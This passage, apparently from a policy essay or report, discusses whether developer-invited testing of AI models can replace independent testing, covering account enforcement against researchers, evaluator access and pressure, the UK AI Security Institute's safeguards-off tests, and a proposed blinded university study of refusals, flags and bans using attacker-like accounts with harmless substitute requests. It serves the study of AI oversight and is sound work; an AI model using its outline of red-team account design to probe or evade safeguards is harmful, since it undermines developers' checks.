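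Enforcement has probably discouraged some research without stopping the field. Researchers who need a single account for all their work and have no contacts at the company are probably most at risk. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes, and researchers without contacts might never hear back.

### Whether invited testing can replace independent testing

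A developer could answer these concerns by inviting more outsiders to test its models. Invited testers can get access that ordinary users lack, such as early versions or versions without safeguards. They can also publish inconvenient results. Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access to Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis still reported how often the model fell back.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside the companies with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic also worked with the consulting company Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

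The same paper argues that this kind of testing still depends on the goodwill of the companies, which set the terms and may leave evaluators too little time to reach a confident conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access to the next model. Auditors in other industries face similar pressure, but mandatory audits and regulators give them more protection. The European code of practice goes some way toward such protection by requiring signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

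In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let the UK AI Security Institute test their new models. On December 1, the institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, run with the safeguards off, so OpenAI evidently didn't shut it out permanently. But even a government institute can't be sure it will be able to test the next model if it needs the company's permission.

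Like registered studies, invited testing also reveals little about how a developer treats people it doesn't recognise, because the developer knows the tester's account. An invited expert could study a model's refusals for months without discovering that an unknown researcher would lose their account after two days of the same work.

A developer could combine the two approaches by paying a university to run tests from ordinary accounts and identify those accounts only afterwards. Some accounts would imitate the toxicologist, some would run refusal studies and some would act like attackers, using harmless substitutes for dangerous requests. The university would then publish how often each group was blocked, flagged or banned, and how long it took to get an account back. The agreement would have to guarantee that the university could publish without the developer's approval.
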